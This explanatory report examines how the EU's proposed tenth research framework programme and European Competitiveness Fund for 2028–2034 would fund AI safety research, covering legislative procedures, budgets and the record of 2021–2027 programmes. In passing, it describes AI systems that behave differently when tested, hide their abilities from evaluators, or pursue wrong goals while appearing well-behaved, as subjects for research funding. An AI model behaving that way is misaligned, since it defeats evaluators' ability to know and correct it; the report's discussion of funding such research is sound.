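# AI safety research in the EU's proposed research programme and competitiveness fund for 2028–2034

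## What are FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund, and who decides what they pay for?

The European Union funds research through seven-year framework programmes. The current one, Horizon Europe 2021–2027, is the ninth. On 16 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a tenth for 2028–2034. It would also be called Horizon Europe, so people who work with it usually call it FP10 to avoid confusion. On the same day the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), a single fund to replace many of the EU's industrial, digital, health, defence and space programmes. The Commission asked for €175 billion for FP10 and €234.3 billion for the ECF. Neither proposal had become law by the end of November 2026.

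FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund would both pay for work on artificial intelligence. Research on keeping AI systems safe would have to compete for that money with research on making them more capable and with projects that put AI to use in places like factories or hospitals. Safety research would compete on better terms if it had a dedicated line, meaning a place that lawmakers or officials reserve for it. They can name the subject in the law, set aside a sum, open calls for it, or attach a safety condition to every AI project, and different people decide in each case.

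### Why the Commission proposed two programmes at once

The EU plans its spending in a multiannual financial framework (MFF), a seven-year budget that caps what each programme can spend. The current one ends in 2027. The next would come to nearly €2 trillion, according to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (2026). A new MFF brings new programmes, and the Commission has proposed reorganising them.

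Its main argument came from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that innovation was central to restoring productivity growth. The European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council establishing Horizon Europe* (2025), which is the FP10 proposal, adopts his ideas of concentrating money on strategic priorities while leaving researchers free to propose their own ideas, supporting more breakthrough innovation, and making access easier for applicants. The Commission had also run a public consultation, which drew 2,034 survey responses and 462 position papers. Respondents complained that applications were slow and laborious, and that EU support was fragmented because projects had to pass from one programme to another as they moved from the laboratory towards the market.

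The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report on the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) looked at 14 existing programmes and compared three ways of arranging them:

- keep all 14, with light coordination;
- keep them, but coordinate them more closely under a single rulebook;
- merge them into a competitiveness fund, in either one or two legal acts.

The Commission preferred the merger, but in two legal acts, one of them just for research. Part of the reason is legal, since Article 182 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a framework programme for research. The Commission also argued that research needs stable funding and some independence because it is slow and hard to plan from above, and that the Horizon Europe name was worth keeping. Researchers had pushed hard for this outcome, according to *European Commission publishes budget proposal for 2028-2034*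 by UKRO, the Brussels office of the UK's research bodies.

The comparison behind the merger was less thorough than usual. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, found significant shortcomings in this one, including on scope and governance. Because the assessment lacked several key elements, the Board made an exception and issued an opinion without its usual verdict. The Commission replied that it had addressed these shortcomings in the two proposals themselves.

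The result is two programmes with interlocking parts. The ECF has four thematic parts, called policy windows, each with its own chapter and budget. According to the European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*, a summary of the proposal, one window covers clean technology and cutting industry's carbon emissions, another covers health, biotechnology and farming, a third is for digital leadership, and the last is for security, defence and space. AI belongs to the Digital Leadership window, along with chips, quantum technology, cloud and networks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would create the ECF, would also repeal the law behind the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's present fund for putting AI and other digital technology to use.

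FP10 also has four parts: Excellent Science, Competitiveness and Society, Innovation, and the European Research Area. Most of the Competitiveness and Society part has the same themes as the ECF's windows, so the heading Digital Leadership appears in both programmes. Under that heading, FP10 would pay for collaborative research, and the ECF would pay mainly for the later stages, up to manufacturing and deployment.

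### From the budget ceiling to a grant

Suppose universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn want EU funding to study whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Money from the EU budget would reach the universities in six steps.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MFF | Spending ceilings for seven years | The Council, unanimously, with Parliament's consent (file 2025/0571) |
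| Regulation | Aims, structure, rules and indicative budget of a programme | Parliament and Council jointly (FP10: 2025/0543; ECF: 2025/0555) |
| Specific programme | How to carry out the framework programme in detail | The Council, after consulting Parliament (2025/0544) |
| Work programme | Calls, their budgets and their conditions | The Commission, with a committee of member states |
| Call | The topic on which applicants may propose projects | The Commission, within the work programme |
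| Grant | Which projects get money | The Commission or its agencies, after an expert evaluation |

The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 governments, but the main bargaining over the MFF takes place among the heads of state and government in the European Council, where one country can hold up the whole package. In June 2026, ministers adopted a partial general approach on the specific programme, which is a negotiating position that leaves out whatever depends on the MFF. The text, in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), puts the budget article in square brackets. The ministers' ECF text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also marks all amounts as pending. Even after a deal on the MFF, Parliament and the Council must vote on a budget each year within its ceilings.

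Parliament and the Council have equal power over the two regulations. Each can amend the Commission's text, and neither regulation becomes law until both institutions have approved the same wording. The European Parliament's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034* (2025) confirms this for FP10, and the Parliament's ECF summary confirms it for the fund. If Parliament and the Council wrote AI safety into either regulation, the Commission could not later remove it on its own.

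For the specific programme, by contrast, the Council must ask for Parliament's opinion but need not follow it, according to the European Parliament's *Specific programme implementing Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034*. Parliament still has some influence over the detail of digital research. In the European Commission's *Council Decision on establishing the Specific Programme implementing Horizon Europe* (2025), the entry for collaborative research on competitiveness is little more than a cross-reference to the window chapters of the ECF regulation. Those chapters describe what digital research should cover, and Parliament has a full vote on that regulation.

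Calls for proposals on a research subject usually come through work programmes. The Commission adopts these as implementing acts, which carry out a law without changing it, after consulting a committee of national officials. Under the advisory procedure, the Commission must consider the committee's opinion but need not follow it. Under the examination procedure, a qualified majority of member states can block the draft. If there is no such majority for or against, the committee gives no opinion and the Commission can normally adopt the draft anyway. The Council's text of June 2026 would prevent the Commission from doing so.

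The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists on excellence alone, is an exception because its own Scientific Council of 22 researchers drafts its work programme. The Commission may depart from the draft only if it thinks the researchers have not respected the founding decision.

For the three universities, the route through Digital Leadership is less obvious. FP10 would pay, but under the Commission's proposal, the topics for research under all four windows would be set in a dedicated part of the ECF's work programmes, which the Commission adopts under ECF rules. The proposed FP10 committee would meet in seven configurations, including one for the ERC and one for research infrastructures, but none covers digital research. Officials from industry or digital ministries, rather than research officials, could therefore represent their country when the Commission picks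 AI topics, although each government can choose whom to send. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025), a table of national comments from October of that year, one comment welcomed the introduction of the examination procedure for ECF work programmes because it gives member states more influence.

The Council's June 2026 text would also add a stage before the work programmes. The European Research Area and Innovation Committee, which deals with research policy, would advise on priorities. The Commission would then write a multiannual strategic document, and the member states' committee would make recommendations based on it. For the competitiveness themes, the FP10 and ECF versions of the document would have to be identical. The process would take place before the first work programmes and again three years into FP10. A subject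 such as AI safety would therefore have two early chances to be included in the priorities, and would be harder to add later if it missed both.

Calls may become vaguer. The Commission wants fewer topics, shorter descriptions and "open topics by default", so that applicants choose their own path to a stated outcome. The three universities could then propose their study under a general AI topic without waiting for a call that mentions deception or testing. But the Commission would not have to fund any safety project under that topic if other proposals scored higher.

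After a call closes, evaluators score each proposal on excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of its implementation. The evaluators may all be independent outside experts. The universities meet the standard entry condition, which is a consortium of at least three independent organisations in three countries. Two of the countries must be member states, and the third must be a member state or an associated country. The universities would hear the result within five months of the deadline and sign a grant agreement within seven, two months sooner than the EU's general financial rules require. The grant could cover up to 100% of their eligible costs, but at most 70% of those of a large company in the same consortium.

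### Trustworthy AI and AI safety research

EU documents mostly use the term "trustworthy AI", which covers AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. An expert group working for the Commission set out this definition in 2019 and broke it down into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination.

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes evaluation (testing what a system can and will do), robustness (keeping it reliable in difficult conditions or under attack), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and alignment (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend).

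Robustness testing is both AI safety research and trustworthy AI as the expert group defines it. For example, an engineer might check whether a car's vision system still recognises a stop sign after someone has put stickers on it.

A bias audit is a clearer case of trustworthy AI. The auditor might compare how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects equally qualified women and men. This work concerns fairness and the law, and its method is mostly statistical. It does not test whether a highly capable system would stay under human control. Some researchers would still call it safety work, and a biased system can do serious harm when it decides who loses welfare payments.

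Dangerous-capability evaluation falls largely outside the everyday sense of trustworthy AI. It tests whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. A model could treat every user fairly, protect their data and explain its answers, and still fail such a test. Alignment research is even further from the everyday sense, because it deals with systems that may competently pursue the wrong goal, perhaps while appearing to behave well. It can fit under the expert group's headings of human oversight and technical safety, but a call on trustworthy AI does not have to include it.

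A dedicated budget line for trustworthy AI is a good sign for AI safety research, but does not guarantee it any money. The Commission could open a call for trustworthy AI and spend its whole budget on bias audits and explanation tools, leaving nothing for alignment. Safety research may also get money under another label, such as cybersecurity or AI testing.

### Timeline

Under the Commission's proposals, FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund would start on 1 January 2028, and UKRO expected a final agreement at the end of 2027.

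- 12 February to 7 May 2025: the Commission holds its public consultation on EU funding for competitiveness.
- 16 July 2025: the Commission proposes the MFF for 2028–2034, FP10, the specific programme and the ECF.
- 24 September 2025: the Council formally asks Parliament for its opinion on the specific programme, in the Council of the EU's *Consultation of the European Parliament by the Council* (2025).
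- 26 June 2026: ministers reach their partial general approach on the specific programme.
- 10 November 2026: Parliament's industry, research and energy committee adopts its position on FP10 and asks for €200 billion, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026).
- 21 November 2026: The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports on a new draft deal from António Costa, the president of the European Council, which cuts the Commission's overall MFF proposal by 10%.
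- Late November 2026: Parliament debates the MFF negotiations in Strasbourg, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).
- 26 November 2026: EU leaders discuss the MFF in Brussels, "light years away" from a deal in the headline of The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal on union’s €1.5 trillion* (2026).
- 28 November 2026: Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports that the summit has brought no agreement and that a deal by the end of the year is in serious doubt.

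## What place did trustworthy AI have in the EU programmes of 2021–2027?

Two current EU programmes have supported AI since 2021, but neither set aside a sum for AI safety research. Horizon Europe 2021–2027 funds research, and the Digital Europe Programme mainly funds the use of digital technology. In Horizon Europe, lawmakers included trustworthy AI in the description of the research but reserved no money for it. In Digital Europe, they reserved about €2 billion for AI and tied it to ethical requirements, but they mainly had deployment in mind.

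The Commission's 2025 proposals would repeal the laws behind both programmes. Those laws are therefore the baseline for judging whether safe or trustworthy AI keeps a dedicated line after 2027.

### Four tests of a dedicated line

The four kinds of dedicated line do not protect a subject equally well:

- Lawmakers name the subject in the legal act. Officials can then open calls on it without having to argue that it belongs in the programme, and they cannot delete the words themselves. They may still spend very little on it.
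- Lawmakers reserve a sum or a share of the budget. This is the best protection against competing subjects, although many of the sums in EU programmes are only indicative.
- The Commission opens calls on the subject alone. Safety projects then compete with each other rather than with every other AI project, but only until the next work programme.
- Lawmakers or officials attach a safety condition to every AI project. A team building a fruit-picking robot would then have to think about safety too. It might satisfy the condition with routine tests, however, and add nothing to what researchers know.

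The two programmes did differently on each test.

| Test | Horizon Europe 2021–2027 | Digital Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the law | Yes: "trustworthy AI", and explainable, ethical and human-controlled AI | AI has its own objective, with a "human-centric" approach; no mention of safety research |
| Reserved sum | None, even for AI as a whole | €2.06 billion for AI, with no share for safety |
| Own calls | Yes for trustworthy AI, at the Commission's choice | Calls for AI, mainly for data, tools and testing facilities |
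| Condition on every AI project | General ethics rules, plus a question about robustness in the application form | Ethical requirements for everything under the AI objective |

### What the Horizon Europe laws contain on AI

AI barely appears in the Horizon Europe regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). An annex lists "artificial intelligence and robotics" as one of ten research areas in the cluster for digital technology, industry and space, usually called Cluster 4. The entry contains nothing on safety, ethics or trust.

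None of the regulation's 92 recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, mentions AI either. In recital 60, by contrast, lawmakers asked for quantum research to have priority within Cluster 4 so that it could reach a budget envisaged in 2018.

The detail on AI is in the annex to the specific programme, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/764* (2021). The introduction to Cluster 4 lists "trustworthy AI" first among its investment priorities, followed by the next generation internet, supercomputing and others. A separate section on AI and robotics sets general duties for developers, who must "ensure the safety and societal and environmental soundness of AI-based applications", consider ethics from the outset, assess risks, and reduce the potential for malicious use and for unintended discrimination, such as gender, racial or disability bias.

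After these duties come six "broad lines", which describe what the programme can fund:

- enabling technologies, "such as explainable AI, ethical AI, human-controlled AI", along with unsupervised machine learning, data efficiency and better interaction between people and machines;
- robots and autonomous systems, with "safe" as the first of several desired qualities;
- human-centric AI technologies;
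- AI research skills and networks across Europe, including a capacity for "closed testing";
- AI and robotics that support people with disabilities and include marginalised people;
- open AI platforms, with shared algorithms and data.

Much AI safety research fits this text. Interpretability research could come under explainable AI, although many researchers in explainable AI try to justify single decisions to users rather than find out how a model works inside. Alignment is closest to human-controlled AI. Tests of whether a model can help an attacker would fit the duty to reduce malicious use. The universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn could have presented their study of models that detect when they are being tested as research on human control.

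But the broad line that covers explainable and human-controlled AI also covers research that makes AI more capable. It includes unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) and data efficiency (learning more from fewer examples). The Commission could spend nearly everything on better learning methods and still follow that line. The words "robustness" and "alignment" do not appear in the AI section.

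The wording still mattered because, under the decision, the Commission's strategic plan must correspond to the activities in the annex. The plan covers up to four years, and member states vote on it under the examination procedure. The work programmes, which contain the calls for proposals, are based on the plan.

Article 2 of the decision also allows the programme to respond to needs that nobody foresaw in 2021, including "emerging opportunities, crises and threats". The Council adopted the decision in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Promoting responsible research, taking account of the precautionary principle, is also among the aims in Article 2. Officials who later wanted a call on the risks of general-purpose models could rely on the clause on unforeseen needs, as well as on the AI section, without a change in the law, but none of these provisions obliged them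 to open one.

### No reserved money for AI in Horizon Europe

The smallest budget figure that covers AI research in the Horizon Europe regulation is the €13.462 billion for all of Cluster 4. That is almost 16% of the €86.1 billion for the programme's civil research and innovation, in the version of the regulation dated 24 December 2025. The cluster also received €171 million in 2018 prices and a quarter of the programme's pandemic recovery money. All this money had to cover satellites, advanced materials, cleaner steel and recycling as well as AI. The distribution is indicative, and the Commission can change most of the sums by up to 10% through the annual budget.

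In the same regulation, lawmakers reserved money for other priorities. At least 35% of spending must contribute to climate objectives, where appropriate. At least 70% of the budget of the European Innovation Council, which backs breakthrough technology and start-ups, must go to small and medium-sized companies. Lawmakers could legally have set a minimum share for trustworthy AI as well, or a minimum share of AI spending for safety.

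The nearest thing to an AI budget came from a partnership. The regulation allows the European Commission to agree research priorities and contributions with outside partners. In its *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership*, the Commission did so for AI, data and robotics with an association called Adra. Early plans for Cluster 4 put the partnership at €1.3 billion for all three fields, with no fixed share for safety. The partnership also gave Adra, which had its own research agenda, a regular say in what the calls should cover. This could help or hurt safety research, depending on what Adra's members wanted.

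### How a legal phrase became a call

The Commission sorts the calls for Cluster 4 into groups called destinations. The 2021–2022 work programme had six, including "A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies", which covered trustworthy AI and ethics along with the next generation internet and digital learning. Trustworthy AI therefore had its own calls, at least in those years. Officials chose to include it, since the law did not require a separate destination or fix its size.

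Many AI projects had a different starting point. The Council's decision also lists AI in its section on manufacturing, alongside "converging technologies" and "digital twin" (a virtual copy of a machine or process), as an example of a technology that could bring "breakthrough innovations" along the value chain. That section does not use the words "explainable", "ethical" or "human-controlled".

The European Commission turned this interest into a 2021 topic, "Artificial Intelligence for sustainable, agile manufacturing", in its work programme for digital, industry and space. The topic was linked to both the AI, data and robotics partnership and Made in Europe, a manufacturing partnership. Its title mentions environmental goals ("sustainable") and the ability to change production quickly ("agile"), but not safety.

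The topic was for an innovation action, which the Horizon Europe regulation defines as work aimed directly at new or improved products, processes or services. It may include prototypes, demonstrations and pilots. Companies can recover up to 70% of their eligible costs and non-profit organisations up to 100%. A research and innovation action aims to establish new knowledge or explore whether an idea is feasible, and can cover up to 100% of eligible costs for all participants. Most alignment and interpretability research has no product to demonstrate, so it would suit a research and innovation action better.

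A consortium that applied under the manufacturing topic might well have included a university group working on reliability. A factory robot that misjudges the position of a worker's hand is a serious hazard, and preventing such errors is safety work. But the group would have had to serve the aims of the topic, so it could hardly have spent the grant on finding out why models behave differently when they are being tested.

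### What conditions did AI projects have to meet?

Every Horizon Europe project has to follow ethics rules, whether or not it involves AI. Applicants must assess their own work for foreseeable ethics issues, including those arising from its likely impact. Officials screen the proposals with the help of ethics experts, look more closely at complex or serious cases, and can carry out checks later. They must reject or terminate any project that is ethically unacceptable.

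These powers are considerable and could be used against an AI project. But the rules, in Article 19, emphasise privacy, data protection, bodily and mental integrity, non-discrimination, health and the environment. They do not require AI systems to be tested for dangerous capabilities. An ethics expert would quickly notice a plan to collect patients' records without consent, but might not notice that a new training method would make models better at deceiving their users, especially if the applicants had not thought of it either.

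The regulation also lists research that the EU will not fund: human cloning for reproduction, most changes to the human genome that children could inherit, and the creation of human embryos purely for research. The list does not include any AI research. The security article deals mostly with classified information and security clearance, although applicants may also have to assess other security issues in their proposals.

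The Commission's standard application form for Horizon Europe asked applicants who planned to use or develop AI to address the technical robustness of their systems. This was the closest Horizon Europe came to a safety condition on all AI projects. An evaluator could mark down a team that had no plan for handling errors or failures. Technical robustness had no award criterion of its own, although the Commission could use the work programme to add details to the three general criteria.

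The question had some weaknesses as a safeguard. Officials write the form, so they can change or remove the question without a vote in Parliament. Applicants answer it before the project starts, when they may have little more than intentions to describe. A good answer improves one proposal but doesn't fund robustness research elsewhere.

### Digital Europe: a sum for AI and binding ethics

Lawmakers gave AI far more prominence in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which created the Digital Europe Programme. AI was one of five objectives, alongside supercomputing, cybersecurity, digital skills, and the wider use of digital technology. Its indicative budget in the original text was €2,061,956,000, which was 27% of the programme's €7.588 billion and second only to supercomputing. Lawmakers have since added a sixth objective and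 revised the sums.

The AI objective also had a condition that Horizon Europe lacked. Article 5 requires the Commission to set ethical requirements for AI in the work programmes, taking into account the recommendations of the expert group that defined trustworthy AI, and to include the relevant requirements in calls, tenders and grant agreements. The Commission carries out checks where appropriate, and can suspend, reduce or end the funding of anyone who does not comply.

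This is the strongest AI-specific condition in either programme, because it is in the law and carries a penalty. It applies to all work under the AI objective, whoever manages the money. AI solutions must also respect privacy and security by design. However, the Commission decides what the ethical requirements are, and it only has to take the expert group's advice into account. It could meet the obligation with rules on personal data and discrimination, without any test of whether people can keep control of a very capable system. Article 5 does not cover AI projects under the programme's other objectives, such as a hospital adopting an AI tool with money for the wider use of digital technology.

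The security rules in Article 12 protect classified information and the EU's essential security interests, and do not concern how an AI model behaves. For security reasons, the Commission can require foreign-controlled companies, and organisations from associated countries, to meet extra conditions before joining AI projects. It can also review proposals that raise security issues.

The larger limitation for safety research is the purpose of the programme. In recital 44, lawmakers described AI, supercomputing and cybersecurity as "sufficiently mature to move beyond the research phase". For AI, they planned three kinds of action:

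- common European data spaces, where companies and public bodies can share data that AI developers need;
- libraries of algorithms that businesses and public authorities can easily use;
- testing and experimentation facilities, which the EU would finance together with member states.

The testing facilities come closest to AI safety. They let developers try out AI in real settings in fields such as health, transport and manufacturing. A company could check, for example, whether its diagnostic software still works with another hospital's scanners. Such tests provide useful evidence about reliability, and researchers could also use some of the equipment and expertise. But a facility built around medical devices or farm machinery is not designed to test whether a general-purpose model can break into a computer network or hide its abilities from an evaluator.

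The reserved sum has not tied the Commission to any particular kind of AI spending either. In October 2025 it changed the 2025–2027 work programme to match its latest political priorities (European Commission, *Digital Europe Programme amended to accelerate the Commission’s digital ambitions*, 2025). One of the main changes was a contribution to AI Gigafactories, very large computing centres for developing advanced AI. The stated aim of the change was faster development, but researchers who study the safety of large models also need computing power and might benefit if they get access.

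### No line for the safety of frontier models

Lawmakers reserved no money in either programme for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They also set no minimum share of AI spending for evaluation, interpretability or alignment, and did not require the Commission to open a call for proposals on any of them. When they wrote about risk, they mostly meant the risks of AI applications, such as robots, hiring tools or medical products. This is understandable, since the laws date from the spring of 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model.

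Safety researchers could still get EU money by joining a larger project that needed their skills, or by applying under a trustworthy AI topic if the Commission opened a suitable one. They could also propose their own subject to the European Research Council. Their funding depended on which topics officials chose or how evaluators judged their proposals. The law gave them a good argument that their work belonged in Horizon Europe, but it did not reserve any of the programme's budget for that work.

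## Where do the Commission's 2025 proposals put AI, and with how much money?

The Commission's proposals of July 2025 put most work on AI under Digital Leadership, a heading that FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund (ECF) share. FP10 would have €16.854 billion for collaborative digital research from 2028 to 2034. The ECF's Digital Leadership window would have €51.493 billion, mainly to bring digital technology to market and into use. Both sums would also cover chips, quantum technology, networks and cybersecurity, and the Commission did not reserve a share of either for AI.

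The Commission would write the calls for collaborative AI research into the ECF's work programmes, so officials would plan this research in the same documents as industrial spending on AI.

### How FP10 money would reach an AI call

The European Commission's FP10 proposal, *Establishing Horizon Europe, the Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), does not mention AI in its articles or recitals. Digital research falls under Part II, Competitiveness and Society. The Competitiveness component covers collaborative research under four chapters of the ECF regulation, one for each policy window, including Chapter VI on Digital Leadership. The Society component would pay for research on problems such as disinformation and migration, along with the EU Missions and a scheme for redesigning neighbourhoods.

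A call for AI research would come about in six steps:

1. In Article 6 of the FP10 regulation, lawmakers give an amount to collaborative research under Chapter VI of the ECF regulation.
2. In the ECF regulation, they set the aims of the digital window (Article 3) and the detailed provisions for carrying it out (Chapter VI).
3. The Commission drafts a work programme for the window. Article 15(3) of the FP10 regulation requires it to put the research into "a specific dedicated part" of that document.
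4. A committee of national officials gives its opinion under the ECF's rules.
5. The Commission adopts the work programme and opens the calls.
6. Applicants compete under FP10's rules on consortia, award criteria and funding rates, together with a few ECF rules that also apply to FP10.

Article 4(3) of the proposed specific programme, the European Commission's *Establishing the Specific Programme implementing Horizon Europe* (2025), contains the same link. Most other parts of FP10, including the European Research Council, the European Innovation Council and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, would keep their own work programmes. The arrangement with the ECF applies only to the Competitiveness component, but that component would get €68.27 billion, or 39% of FP10.

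Under Article 15(2) of the ECF proposal (European Commission, *Establishing the European Competitiveness Fund*, 2025), the research part of a work programme also has a "dedicated budget", so the study planned by the universities in Leuven, Turin and Tallinn would not have to compete with a new data centre for the same money.

AI safety research might have to compete with projects that are close to the market. FP10 would require a balance between lower and higher technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. Grants could go up to level 8 of 9, and the Commission could allow large-scale product validation in some calls under Part II. FP10 would also drop the present distinction between research and innovation actions and innovation actions. A single AI call could then attract both a university team studying the inner workings of a model and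 a company preparing a product for launch.

### Who would set the agenda for AI research?

The Commission would have more freedom over digital research than it has now. The FP10 regulation proposed in July 2025 contains no strategic plan like the one member states vote on under Horizon Europe 2021–2027. Article 15(3) of the ECF proposal prescribes the advisory procedure for the digital work programmes, so national officials could not block a draft.

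The European Commission justified this choice in recital 87. It argued that work programmes are a matter of carrying out the budget and would not normally need formal implementing acts. It still wanted to consult member states, so that EU spending would fit with their own. It proposed the stricter examination procedure for defence, space and civil security because of the "sensitivity" of those areas, but not for digital technology, including AI.

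Governments could not gain influence by delaying a work programme either. If one was not in place by 1 October of the year before it was due to start, the Commission would have to adopt it by 15 October, with immediate effect. The Commission could also adopt a programme immediately in a crisis or similar emergency. A serious AI accident might qualify, and the Commission could then fund urgent research without waiting for the next regular programme. However, the clause does not mention AI, and the Commission would have to justify the urgency.

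Outside advice would come mainly through a new Strategic Stakeholders Board. The Commission would choose its members after an open call, for four-year terms renewable once, and would have to balance sectors, types and sizes of organisation, expertise, gender, age and geography. Private investors are the only type of organisation that Article 14 names. The board would advise on long-term trends in competitiveness, on areas where markets invest too little, and on groups of strategic projects. An observatory of emerging technologies would provide it with information. The Commission would also have to set up at least one platform for each window to consult stakeholders on the work programmes.

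AI safety researchers could take part in all of this. They could point out, for example, that companies have weak incentives to publish research on the dangers of their own products, a market failure of the kind the board is supposed to identify. But they would have no guaranteed seat and would have to make their case to a body focused mainly on competitiveness.

A partnership with the Commission, like the one Adra has now, would be another way to influence the calls. The Commission would propose the areas for the 2028–2034 partnerships and select the partnerships by competition. Unless an exception was justified, each would need public bodies from at least five member states and private members representing substantial parts of their sector. The partners would also have to contribute at least as much as the EU. Large companies can do this by paying for their own part in the projects, but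 a university institute or a small non-profit would find it much harder.

There is a good case for planning research and deployment together. If researchers found a reliable way to test whether an AI system conceals its abilities, the Commission could use the same work programme to plan a trial at a testing facility and then support for public authorities that want to use the method. At present, such a project has to move from Horizon Europe to Digital Europe, and respondents to the Commission's consultation complained about this kind of break.

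The disadvantage is that research may serve the deployment plans. Officials who have budgeted for computing centres and the adoption of AI in industry will probably think first of research that makes those investments pay off. Some of that research would be safety work, since factories need reliable robots. Research on risks that do not yet affect any customer is harder to fit into such a plan. The Commission could still fund it, but somebody would have to argue for including it in each work programme.

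### What ECF rules would apply to the research?

Article 20 of the FP10 proposal applies several ECF rules to the whole of FP10, including those on "EU preference". Under the EU preference rules, the Commission could limit a call to organisations established in member states and, where appropriate, other eligible countries. It could require participants to keep control over their results, free of restrictions imposed from elsewhere. It could also forbid them to transfer or license results to a country the call excludes, during the project and for five years afterwards. Participants who did so might have to repay the grant.

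These conditions are optional. They make sense for chip designs but could cause problems for safety research. Suppose the three universities developed a good test for deceptive behaviour. They would want every major AI developer to use it, because a dangerous model can do harm in Europe no matter where its developer is based. A ban on licensing the test to excluded countries could prevent such wide use. The universities might do better to publish the method openly, if the call allowed it.

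FP10 would also adopt the ECF's accelerated procedures. According to recital 62 of the ECF proposal, the Commission could, in justified cases and without a new competition, continue funding a successful project or fund an excellent one that had previously missed out. This could spare a good safety team a year or more of waiting, but it could also use money that would otherwise have gone to an open call.

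### How much money would the digital themes get?

All the Commission's figures are in current prices, so they include expected inflation. The distribution within each programme is indicative. The table compares the amounts for the four shared themes, using Article 6 of the Commission's FP10 proposal and Article 4 of its ECF proposal. The last column gives FP10's share of each combined amount.

| Theme | FP10 collaborative research | ECF window | FP10 share |
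|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | €25.331 billion | €26.210 billion | 49% |
| Health, biotech, agriculture and bioeconomy | €19.650 billion | €20.393 billion | 49% |
| Digital leadership | €16.854 billion | €51.493 billion | 25% |
| Resilience and security, defence industry and space | €6.435 billion | €125.204 billion | 5% |

Digital research would receive about 9.6% of FP10's €175.002 billion. The Digital Leadership window would receive about 22% of the ECF's €234.3 billion, more than the clean transition and health windows combined. Over half of the fund would go to resilience, defence and space, and €11 billion would go to activities that serve all the windows, such as advice for companies.

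The balance between research and later stages differs greatly by theme. In clean technology and health, the Commission proposed almost as much for FP10 research as for the ECF window. In digital technology, it proposed three times as much for the ECF as for FP10 research. This split only roughly measures research spending, because the ECF can also support applied research and its defence money includes a separate research programme. Still, the proposals lean much more towards building and using technology in digital policy than in clean technology or health. This is partly because digital infrastructure, such as a submarine cable or a supercomputer, costs far more than a typical research project.

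Both digital amounts are large compared with the current programmes. The €16.854 billion for research is a quarter more than the €13.462 billion for Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe 2021–2027, which also funds space research and cleaner industry, areas that would move to other themes. The ECF's digital window is nearly seven times the original budget of the Digital Europe Programme, though it would cover more tasks, including the cross-border digital networks that the EU now supports through its infrastructure fund, the Connecting Europe Facility.

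Inflation reduces the real value of the increase. The Commission assumes prices rise by a fixed 2% a year. If the digital research budget were spread across the years in the same way as the rest of Part II, its €16.854 billion would be worth about €15 billion in 2025 prices.

A new subject included in the first work programme would also start in the year with the smallest budget. The financial statement attached to the FP10 proposal gives Part II €7.042 billion in 2028 and between €10.9 billion and €11.7 billion in each later year. If digital research followed the same pattern, it would have around €1.6 billion in 2028 and €2.4 billion to €2.6 billion a year after that.

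### Why is neither figure an AI budget?

Article 4 of the ECF proposal gives a single figure for the whole digital window, and Article 6 of the FP10 proposal gives a single figure for all digital research. Neither divides the money by technology. By contrast, lawmakers gave AI its own objective in the Digital Europe Programme and about 27% of the original budget. The same share of the ECF's digital window would be about €14 billion, but Article 4 does not require the Commission to keep to that share.

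The FP10 financial statement is even less specific. In it, the European Commission asked for only five lines in the EU budget, one for each of the programme's four parts and one for administrative support. Neither digital research nor AI has its own line. When Parliament and the Council vote on the budget each year, they would see one sum for all of Competitiveness and Society, which also includes research on cancer drugs, batteries and farming. To find out how much was going to AI, they would have to add up the calls in the work programmes.

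The statement contains €875 million for "digital technology-related investments", but this is for the IT systems that the Commission needs to run the programme, not for digital research.

AI will compete with many other fields for the digital money. Recitals 26 and 28 of the ECF proposal list semiconductors, robotics, quantum technology, digital identity, cloud services, supercomputing, communication networks, submarine cables, underwater observation and cybersecurity. The window's objective in Article 3 also includes support for the cultural and creative industries. Some of these are also useful for AI, so it is difficult to separate an AI budget from the rest. For example, a new supercomputer might be used half the time to train language models and half the time to simulate the climate.

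The two digital figures also leave out AI work under other headings, such as hospital diagnostic software funded by the health window. The total for AI could therefore be well below the digital figures or, in theory, include large sums from outside them.

The amounts can also change over the seven years. In recital 41 of the ECF proposal, the Commission asks for flexibility to move money between windows as new challenges arise, while keeping a minimum in each for long-term commitments. Its examples of projects that need such commitments include AI infrastructure, supercomputing, satellites and hydrogen, but not research calls.

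Even a small share of FP10's digital research money would matter a good deal to AI safety researchers. One per cent is about €169 million over seven years, or €24 million a year, which could fund eight grants of €3 million every year. The budget articles do not fix a share for safety research, so the work programmes would determine whether it gets nothing, one per cent or five.

### What would the digital window pay for in AI?

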